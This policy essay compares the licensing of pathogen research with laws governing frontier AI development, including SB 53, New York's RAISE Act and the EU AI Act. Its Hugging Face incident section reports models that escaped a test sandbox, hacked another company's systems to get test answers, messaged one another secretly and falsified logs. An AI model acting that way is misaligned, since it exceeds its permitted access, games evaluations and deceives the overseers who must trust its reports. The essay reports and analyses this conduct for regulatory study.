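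Israel requires permission at two levels. The Knesset's *חוק הסדרת מחקרים במחוללי מחלות ביולוגיים* (2008; roughly, "Regulation of Research into Biological Disease Agents Law") lets only institutions recognised by the director-general of the Health Ministry hold or study the agents on its list. A committee within each institution must then approve each agent the institution holds and each research project. The law exempts the defence establishment, which follows directives from its own officials.

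China regulates both laboratories and research. Under the text published as China Daily's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), individuals may not set up pathogen laboratories, and organisations must get approval or file a record with the authorities. An experiment on a highly pathogenic microbe needs separate approval from a health or agriculture department at provincial level or above. The law also sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations legally established in China may do high- or medium-risk research, and they must first get approval or file a record. The law took effect in April 2021, and NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* records an amendment in April 2024.

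The Chinese risk tiers depend on a catalogue that assigns each kind of research to a tier. The ministries had not published one when the law firm Covington & Burling reviewed the new law in *China Enacts Biosecurity Law* (2020). China had already classified research by risk in measures issued in 2017, but Zhou explains in *Biosafety Law* that those measures lacked the legal rank to support specific penalties. Reviewers may still lack practical tools. A 2026 Chinese paper, *Development of a risk management tool for Dual-use research of concern*, describes such a gap and proposes a decision tree and a 30-point score to fill it.

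The table compares who enforces each law and the main penalties. The Israeli entry follows the 2008 text, and the Chinese entry follows China Daily's English version of the 2020 text.

| Country | Who grants permission | Who inspects | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Minister of Health | Inspectors whom the Minister designates | Up to C$250,000 and six months in prison for Risk Group 2; in other cases usually up to C$1 million and five years |
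| United States | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service | The same two agencies | Up to five years in prison for unregistered possession; civil fines |
| Israel | Health Ministry's director-general for institutions; a committee for agents and research | Health Ministry inspectors | Three years in prison or a fine outside a recognised institution; six months or a fine inside one without committee approval |
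| China | Health, agriculture or science authorities, depending on the activity | Government departments; police also supervise security at high-level laboratories | Fines of 1 million yuan or more and long career bans for prohibited research; much less for an unapproved pathogen experiment |

In China, if a high-level laboratory experiments on a highly pathogenic microbe without approval and nothing serious follows, officials only issue a warning, order it to stop, and have it destroy or hand over the microbes. Prosecutors can still act if the conduct is a crime under another law. Canada can punish a researcher for creating a risk even if no one falls ill. Someone who fails to take reasonable precautions and shows reckless disregard for others' safety can go to prison for up to ten years.

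### Permission to possess and permission to experiment

In the United States, a company with no public funding must register to run the experiment to make bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, because the virus is a select agent. The company has to describe its work, and its registration must cover any new activity. But the experiment itself needs approval only if it is on a short list of "restricted experiments." That list includes giving an agent resistance to a drug used against it and making certain very potent toxins, but not making bird flu more transmissible.

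In Canada, a licence can name particular pathogens or cover a whole risk group, so a laboratory with permission to produce Risk Group 3 pathogens might already have the licence it needs. That licence would no longer be enough if the altered virus belonged in Risk Group 4, but the company might learn this only after making the virus. The Minister can attach conditions to a licence, and Pannu and colleagues note that Canada requires research institutions to have dual-use policies approved by the Public Health Agency.

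Israel would require a committee to approve the experiment. The committee must consider whether the research could make an agent more harmful, more resistant to drugs or disinfectants, or harder to detect. It reports an approval within three days to the director-general, who then has 14 days to suspend it. The weakness is that an institution may have its own committee, made up of three of its senior researchers, who would be judging a colleague's project.

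China would also require approval for the experiment if officials classed the virus as highly pathogenic. That approval mainly controls which laboratory may handle the virus, and the law does not list enhancement as a separate ground for refusal. The risk tiers could fill this gap if the catalogue puts such experiments in a high tier.

A newly created organism may not be on any list. Israel addresses this by requiring scientists who work with an unlisted microbe to stop and apply for permission to continue if they find a way to make it more virulent, more transmissible or able to infect people. The rule covers research that needed no permission at the start, but it depends on the scientist to recognise the danger, and by then the organism may already exist.

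In 2021, American officials tried listing organisms by how someone might make them, adding viruses that combine SARS-CoV-2 with genes that make the original SARS virus dangerous. This works for dangers that officials can foresee and define. Canada's law covers any microbe that fits a risk group, so officials don't have to foresee each one. It would probably cover a mirror bacterium if the bacterium could infect people as feared, but probably not a mirror ribosome, which could not cause disease by itself. Proof is also a problem because the Canadian offence requires a person to act knowingly. A researcher who honestly misjudged what a new organism could do might have a defence.

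### Two precedents for licensing the research itself

Cambridge, Massachusetts, turned a funding condition into a local law in 1977. The year before, Harvard had planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA work, and some residents and scientists feared that altered bacteria would escape. The city council held hearings, obtained a temporary pause on the riskier experiments and appointed a review board made up mostly of laypeople. The board heard experts on both sides and concluded that the research could go ahead with safeguards.

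The resulting ordinance made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone who did recombinant DNA research in the city, including private companies, and added some precautions. It also created a local biohazards committee and barred work that needed the highest level of containment. The council added a permit requirement in 1981, as biotechnology firms were arriving.

Cambridge showed that a government could apply safety rules to private research without inventing a new scientific standard. The city was small enough for officials to know where the work was happening, and the first version of its ordinance did not require a licence for each experiment. British law on human embryos comes much closer to requiring one.

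The UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, as amended, bars anyone from creating, keeping or using a human embryo outside the body without a licence. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses each research project separately, for at most three years. It must be satisfied that the project serves a purpose named in the Act and needs to use embryos. Outside experts review the science, inspectors visit the laboratory, and a committee decides. Unlicensed research is punishable by up to two years in prison, and keeping an embryo for more than 14 days, which no licence can permit, by up to ten years.

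Kathy Niakan of the Francis Crick Institute in London, for example, already had a licence for embryo research when she applied in September 2015 to use gene editing. The Authority approved the change early in 2016, but barred her from starting until a research ethics committee had also agreed. She had needed the Authority's approval because her existing licence did not allow her to alter the embryos' genes, whereas a laboratory with permission to handle a pathogen may already be free to modify it.

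The test of necessity would suit pathogen research well. Pannu and colleagues want reviewers to ask whether there are safer ways to get comparable information. To get a licence, an applicant would then have to explain why a harmless strain or a computer model would not do. But Britain has few embryo projects and an embryo is usually easy to identify, whereas thousands of laboratories handle microbes, most of them for harmless purposes. Reviewing every project would be wasteful, so the law would have to define a much smaller class of experiments that need individual approval.

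### What the enforcement record contains

The Federal Select Agent Program, which two American agencies run together, had 230 registered institutions in 2024 and carried out 196 inspections. Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses. One missing sample was later found, and the programme attributed the other eight reports to record-keeping errors. There were also 273 reports of releases, but no release caused illness or spread outside a laboratory.

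Under the regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a release includes an occupational exposure or any escape beyond the primary containment barriers, so a dropped vial could qualify even if nothing leaves the building. Laboratories reported 193 releases in 2018, according to a government letter quoted in Judicial Watch's *Records Reveal Safety Lapses, Violations at US Labs*. The number has risen since then, and the totals don't show whether accidents have become more common or staff report more of them. But they give regulators a record of small failures, which no funding condition produces for private laboratories.

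The programme suspended or revoked no registrations in 2024, but its enforcement guide, *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, provides for suspending an entire institution when a violation creates an imminent danger. CDC used this power against Texas A&M University in 2007. A worker there had caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, from a select agent the year before, and the university had not reported it. The university later paid $1 million, and the size of the payment suggests that the rules have some force. However, inspectors had not found the violation. A campaign group discovered the infection through a public records request.

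Criminal cases are rare and do not always concern safety. Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, told officials in 2003 that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. A jury acquitted him of most of the plague-related charges but convicted him of shipping samples to Tanzania improperly and of fraud over research contracts. He received two years in prison. In 2018, a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge of possessing ricin without registration because the criminal statute still referred to an old list in the regulations, which officials had since reorganised. Congress closed the loophole in 2019.

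### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. The warehouse contained an unlicensed laboratory belonging to Prestige Biotech. Officials found nearly a thousand mice and thousands of vials, some labeled with the names of diseases such as HIV and malaria. The CDC identified at least 20 potentially infectious agents from the labels.

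CDC found no evidence of select agents, so the federal registration rules did not apply. A congressional committee criticised the agency for relying on labels and declining to test the samples, and reported that one freezer was labelled "Ebola". Without tests, nobody could be sure what the vials contained. In 2023, federal prosecutors charged Jia Bei Zhu, who ran the business, with offences involving COVID-19 tests and false statements to the Food and Drug Administration, but not with illegal possession of pathogens.

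Canadian law would have made the case simpler. Knowingly possessing even one Risk Group 2 pathogen without a licence would have been an offence, and inspectors could have entered the warehouse and seized the samples. But they would still have had to know that the laboratory existed. The Reedley laboratory was found because someone noticed a hose, and a licensing register would not reveal a laboratory that never applied for a licence.

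Members of Congress from California responded with the Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act, which they introduced in 2023 and again in 2025. It would require sellers of highly infectious agents to keep records of their customers, and it would direct officials to look for gaps in the oversight of private laboratories. Investigators could use the sales records to find a laboratory that never applied for a licence. The bill does not appear to have become law, and it would not create a general licence to possess pathogens.

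### Cost, delay and relocation

Licensing makes research more expensive, and evidence suggests the increase can be large. In a 2010 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Beatrice Dias and colleagues found that funding per published paper on anthrax and Ebola rose by a factor of roughly two to five after the United States tightened its select agent rules in 2001 and 2002. Yet the number of papers and researchers grew. A boom in biodefence funding may explain both findings, since money can grow faster than useful projects, so the study does not isolate the cost of regulation. Still, the growth in papers and researchers makes it hard to argue that the rules shut the field down.

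The burden also depends on how many laboratories need permission. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *PHAC Biosecurity Program Annual Report 2018–2019* lists 986 licences in effect in March 2019, including 916 for Risk Group 2 and only two for Risk Group 4. Canada, with roughly an eighth of the population of the United States, therefore had about four times as many licences as the United States had registered institutions in 2024. The comparison is rough because an institution can hold several licences. Most of the Canadian licences concern microbes that could not cause a global catastrophe, but the laboratory that American regulators missed in Reedley was of the same kind as those holding these licences.

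Delay matters most during an outbreak, when scientists may need to study a new virus within days. Canada's amended Act lets the Minister vary an existing licence for up to 90 days in urgent circumstances, even when the holder fails the usual residence requirements. In routine oversight, the US Federal Select Agent Program took an average of 19 business days to issue a final inspection report in 2025, according to its own summary, and that covers only the paperwork after a visit. An emergency power is a reasonable answer to the objection if officials can use it quickly and it does not become a way around safety checks.

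Another fear is that scientists will take their work elsewhere. In 1978, a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert wanted to clone the human insulin gene. American guidelines required the highest level of containment, and Cambridge did not allow work at that level, so the team flew to Porton Down, a British government laboratory. The experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. The move was expensive, but it took the work to a more secure building. Biotechnology companies also kept coming to Cambridge after the ordinance, and the city became one of the industry's main centres worldwide. Clear local rules may have helped, because investors knew what the city would allow. A company determined to avoid regulation could still choose a country with weaker rules, and neither Cambridge nor Canada could stop it.

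### Rules that age

A licensing statute can become outdated because a legislature has to define an activity while scientists are still developing it. The British Act of 1990 defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation. When cloning became possible, a court ruled in 2001 that the definition did not cover a cloned embryo, which is made without fertilisation. Parliament quickly banned reproductive cloning. Higher courts then read the Act more broadly, and the House of Lords confirmed in 2003 that cloned embryos needed a licence. Scientists can now grow structures from stem cells that resemble early embryos, and these generally fall outside the Act. British researchers published a voluntary code for work with these structures in 2024.

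Pathogen laws have the same problem. The Asia CHS's *Emerging Biosecurity Landscape in China* (2026) finds that biotechnology is outpacing some of China's oversight, even though the country's law is only a few years old. Canada's risk groups should stay current longer than a list of named pathogens, but they make it harder for scientists to know whether they are committing an offence. That uncertainty matters more when the penalty is prison than when it is the loss of a grant.

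A legislature can reduce this uncertainty by fixing the basic offence and letting officials update the details. Canada's Minister can amend the registry, and holders of a newly listed pathogen have 30 days to get a licence, transfer it or dispose of it. For a listed microbe, prosecutors must prove that the registry was reasonably accessible and showed the correct risk group at the time. Officials could use the same method to specify which experiments need their own licence, such as making a bird flu virus more transmissible in mammals, and to give researchers a binding answer in doubtful cases. Any law that licensed the training of AI models would need a similar way to revise its threshold.

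## What does the law ask of companies doing frontier AI research?

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a licence to train the most capable AI models. The main laws instead require developers to publish safety plans, assess risks and report certain accidents. Many of these duties begin only when a company releases a model, but a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test broke into another company's systems, and California officials decided that the state's AI safety law did not require a report.

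### When a duty begins

A frontier model goes through roughly three stages. During training, the developer runs a huge number of calculations to build the model. During internal use, the developer's staff test the model and often use it in their work, including research into the next model. On release, customers or the public get access.

A law that applies only after a model's release deals mainly with misuse by outsiders, such as customers. But a thief can copy the model as soon as it exists, and its developers can lose control of it before anyone else has used it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) predicts that companies will be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get.

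There are good reasons to delay legal requirements until a model's release, since companies abandon many experimental models and nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. But a company can protect its computers against theft, or make sure it can shut a model down, without knowing exactly what the model will be able to do. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required both precautions before training began.

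### The laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect their models from theft (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The state does not set an acceptable level of risk or approve the framework.

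SB 53 requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, and normally to send the state a summary every three months. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of event. The text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, covers risks from developing and storing a model as well as from deploying it. The threshold is far below a global catastrophe, so the law probably covers many smaller disasters that could give warning of a larger one.

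New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers less time to report incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. An earlier version would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers dropped that ban, so New York officials will receive information but will not decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

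Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as the other two state laws. Arnold and Llerena criticise the limits on what Illinois officials may do with the assessments of internal use they collect. If a company told the state about a surprising advance or deceptive behaviour by a model, the state might be unable to pass this on to federal national security officials. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the New York and Illinois laws as stronger than California's and reports that OpenAI has backed them.

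The EU AI Act places duties on all providers of general-purpose models and further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". The latter must test their models, reduce serious risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the Act's computing threshold, or of learning that it will. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine these companies in August 2026.

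| Law | Who is covered | Main duties by the time of release | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, report on each new model, regular summaries of internal risks | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, with the same computing and revenue thresholds | Safety framework, report on each new model | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
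| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Notice to the Commission, technical documentation, testing, risk reduction, cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

An operation is a single calculation. A common way to estimate how many operations it took to train a model is to multiply its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU's threshold and below California's. The estimate is a poor measure of danger, because developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computation.

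The fines differ even more. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe the EU up to $600 million, whereas California's maximum for one violation would be $1 million. A large developer could easily treat the California fine as a cost of doing business, although it might still fear the publicity.

### Research before release under the EU Act

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places an AI system or model on the market or puts it into service. "Placing on the market" means first making a system or model available in the EU as part of a business. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, which can include the developer's own use. On most readings, training alone is therefore outside the Act, but it is unclear whether the Act applies once staff start using the model for their work.

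Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act covers most internal use. A developer that gives its European staff an AI system may have put it into service "for own use", and those staff may also count as deploying it in the EU. The paper also argues that using a system inside the developer's own business can amount to placing it on the market. Even if the system runs in California, the Act might apply when employees in Europe use its output.

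The main objection is that the Act distinguishes models, which are trained components, from systems, which are working products built around them. For general-purpose models, the article on the Act's scope mentions only placing them on the market, not putting them into service. A company could therefore argue that the duties for models don't apply to a model it keeps to itself. Apollo replies that developers nearly always build a model into a system before using it, and that Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, then treats the model as placed on the market.

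Recital 97 also provides some support for the other side. It excludes models that a company uses only for research, development and prototyping before marketing them, and some that it uses only in minor internal processes. But under the same recital, the relevant duties should always apply to models with systemic risk. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but are not binding, so neither side can rely on this one alone.

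Article 2(6) separately exempts systems and models whose sole purpose is scientific research and development. Apollo thinks this exemption is narrow, because the Act contrasts scientific research with research aimed at a product. A small model built to study how neural networks store information would probably qualify, but a model that helps engineers build the next commercial model probably would not, even if the engineers call their work research.

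Apollo has the better argument for systems that staff use every day, because the Act's definition includes "own use". Its case is weaker for a model still being evaluated, because evaluation looks like the testing that Article 2(8) exempts. Apollo called the question open in December 2025, and no court appears to have settled it since. If internal use is exempt, a company could use its most powerful model for months and have few obligations under EU law until it decided to sell access.

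### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment while the company was testing how well they could hack with certain safeguards switched off. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI later disclosed that its models were responsible.

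SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
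2. A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

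The first category did not apply because nobody had stolen OpenAI's weights and injured someone as a result. The damage was far too small for the second. The third comes closest to describing what happened, but it requires that someone be hurt by the loss of control of a model. Only the fourth could apply without physical injury or enormous damage.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that lawmakers did not mean SB 53 to cover every breach involving an AI company. The law did not cover later disclosures of unauthorised access by Anthropic and Meta models either.

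The office's conclusion is reasonable, but lawyers could dispute it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the text excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question, and OpenAI had designed its evaluation to test hacking inside a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena think this part of the definition was arguably met.

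They were less sure about deception, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, after Snow had testified, investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found that the models had sent one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. That looks much more like deception against the developer, although a lawyer for OpenAI could still dispute whether an AI model can deceive in the legal sense.

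The requirement of a materially greater catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Stealing test answers is far less serious than killing 50 people, but models that escape a test, cooperate and conceal what they did have shown several abilities that a far more damaging attack would need. Officials would have to judge how much this one event increased the danger, which would require a detailed report. Arnold and Llerena mainly criticize the law for requiring companies and officials to make that judgment before anyone has to file the report.

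European law might have treated the event differently. Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act probably exempted the evaluation of the unreleased model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, would have been subject to the Act if OpenAI had already put it on the EU market. Even then, the Act defines a serious incident as one that involves harm such as death, major disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, also includes serious cybersecurity breaches among the incidents to report, so it comes closer to covering the hack.

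### What lawyers would change

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report any event that could change what officials believe about a risk. This would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures, even if nobody was hurt. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. The Hugging Face hack would clearly have to be reported under this test.

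A broader duty would produce many more reports, so they also suggest ways to reduce the work. A company dealing with an emergency could send a short notice first and a full account later. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports, with some details anonymized. The current state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary, which takes the company little effort to provide, but officials learn almost nothing from it about why the company's precautions failed.

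The investigation of the July hack shows why officials might need powers to demand records. OpenAI chose to let METR and Redwood Research investigate, but limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. The investigators, who also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how well the company had responded, learned a good deal about the models but much less about the company's mistakes.

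Arnold and Llerena would let an agency update the list of reportable events and investigate serious ones. They also want minimum standards for risk assessments. A company that must report only the dangers it finds could report less by looking less carefully. Liability law can discourage testing in the same way.

### Investigation, lawsuit and proposed amendments

California could also use laws other than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the hack in August 2026. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that he served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. He already had some influence over the company. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, his approval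 of OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 came with a binding security agreement that requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. His office alleges in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes accusations of deceptive safety claims and public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the community. No court appears to have ruled on these allegations by early December.

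The suit is important because it concerns how OpenAI tested models it had not released. General laws can apply to that conduct even when SB 53 requires no report. But they do not specify in advance what kind of test environment is good enough, and a judge would have to decide this long after the event.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked for a stricter SB 53 that would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. It defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise confidential information. This definition closely fits the Hugging Face hack, but it might miss a model that deceived its own developer without accessing anyone else's systems.

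The request was a reversal, because OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that new duties could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford large safety teams. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules a year earlier. The revenue threshold addresses much of this objection for now, since a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue would be exempt from most of the law. It also means that a small company with a very capable model would face few duties.

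The amendments probably did not pass. OpenAI requested them in the last days of the legislative session, and Mission Local still described the gap in the law in September. SB 53 requires the state to revisit the law every year, so lawmakers will have another chance in 2027.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. The bill would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request. But to count as an incident, the behavior also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised some of the same arguments. The audits might have made more difference, because they did not depend on anyone deciding that an incident was serious enough to report.

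### Congress and the states

Congress does not appear to have passed a comprehensive AI law by December 2026, and it has not stopped states from making their own. In November 2025, Republicans tried to add a provision to the annual defence bill that would have pre-empted, or overridden, state AI laws. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* describes this as a last-minute attempt. Congress left the provision out of the final act.

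In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. OpenAI favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, wants a federal law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development.

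Federal pre-emption of state laws would help companies that dislike complying with several sets of rules. It might also improve safety if Congress created strong federal duties, because state agencies often lack staff who understand frontier models or have access to classified intelligence. Without such duties, pre-emption would remove the only American laws written specifically for catastrophic risks from these models.

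### Licensing a training run

Developers could be required to get a licence before releasing a model or, more radically, before training it. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate committee that a new agency license AI development above a certain level of capability. Later that year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would have required developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent licensing body. Neither proposal became law.

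Later bills have mostly focused on release. *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, a 2024 U.S. Senate bill that Congress never passed, would have put such an office in the Commerce Department. S. 2938, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would bar companies from deploying an advanced system unless they take part in a federal evaluation programme. The minimum fine of $1 million for each day of a violation would be a much stronger deterrent than SB 53, but a developer could still train a model and use it internally.

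A developer would apply for a training licence before starting the run. It might have to explain how large the run will be, what abilities it expects the model to have, who will have access and how it can stop the model. Officials could approve the run in stages and require new tests before it continues. This resembles British embryo licensing more closely than a permit to possess a microbe, because officials would examine a particular project.

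The case for such a licence is strongest if a model could become uncontrollable during training or as soon as staff begin using it, because a review before release would then come too late. The licence would also protect the public from the theft of a dangerous model that the developer never intended to sell. Representative Ro Khanna, who does not regret opposing SB 1047, told Mission Local that he wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. He blames this training for the July incident.

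Licensing faces serious practical objections. The applicant does not know exactly what the model will be able to do, and the agency knows even less. A computing threshold is easy to apply at the outset, but it may cover harmless models and miss a dangerous one that a company trained efficiently. Frequent approvals could also slow research that makes models safer. These problems favour a licence whose conditions tighten as tests reveal more about the model, rather than one final decision before training. Opponents would probably also challenge any licence on free speech grounds.

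### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most far-reaching American proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would ban some AI research permanently and pause much of the rest. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Congress has not passed it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, but its sponsors can reintroduce it.

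*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that would ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

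People who violated the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty" in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The phrase usually means dissolving a company or ending its right to do business. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous abilities from other systems.

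The first definition is difficult to apply to models already on sale. It is unclear whether a model must outperform an ordinary adult or the best human expert in each field. Current models can write software, translate and answer technical questions in many subjects, so they might outperform an ordinary adult if most of the chosen tasks involved desk work, but they would have more trouble outperforming the best experts. The result would also depend on how the department counted tasks, since it could treat mathematics as one domain or divide it into many.

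The sponsors' early summary set an even lower bar, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day the sponsors announced the bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought the model could qualify as artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI about as capable as people. If he was right, Astra might have been illegal under the early wording. The introduced version requires a system to exceed human performance, so matching it would not be enough.

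The second definition avoids comparing exam scores or jobs, but nobody can safely test whether a model could destroy humanity. Regulators would have to infer this from simpler abilities, such as hacking, designing weapons and evading control. The bill tries to address this problem by also banning systems that have any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics".

Those characteristics are much easier to find in current models. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to get around restrictions and hack computers, to deceive people, to modify the system's own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, including inside a company.

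Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to hack computers and automate research into smarter AI. The magazine also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the bill also covers automating it. Read literally, the ban would apply to leading models that people already use, and someone with a downloaded copy of a capable model could be possessing it illegally.

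Supporters could argue that this breadth is deliberate, because a ban that waited for proof of superintelligence would come too late, and that the department could have companies remove a dangerous trait rather than destroy the model. But criminal law needs clearer boundaries than an agency's safety guidance. The penalties also apply to reckless violations, so a researcher could be punished without intending to build a banned system. If experts can reasonably disagree about whether a model has a forbidden trait, a 20-year maximum sentence is hard to justify without a way to get a binding answer in advance.

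Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let companies make more powerful products when their leaders admit they are losing control. Casar objects to letting companies choose their own level of risk, which he says no other industry does. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the current path. These employees have some relevant knowledge and are endorsing a bill that could end their own projects, though their support does not prove that the danger is as great as Scholz thinks.

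ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, responds that a ban would mean giving up medical advances, scientific research and lower costs. Casar also hopes for medical breakthroughs and says the bill would not pause all AI. Smaller and specialised systems could continue, but some benefits may depend on general models above the 10²⁵ threshold. The Alliance for Secure AI, which also worries about superintelligence, wants a more measured approach and a verifiable agreement between the United States and China.

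An American ban would not stop a Chinese developer. Sanders and Casar would have the government seek international agreements, but the first pause would begin without waiting for one. President Trump describes superintelligence as a race that the United States must win. A pause at home could make things worse if the main danger is that another country builds superintelligence first, but winning the race would not help if any superintelligence would escape human control.

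Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI that then repeats the process. He hopes some Republicans would support this narrower bill. The larger bill uses the term once without defining it, and a new bill would have to distinguish a self-improving system from ordinary software that helps an engineer write code.

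### When a company's own precautions become duties

AI companies already take some of the steps that these bills would require. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluation of the company's most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

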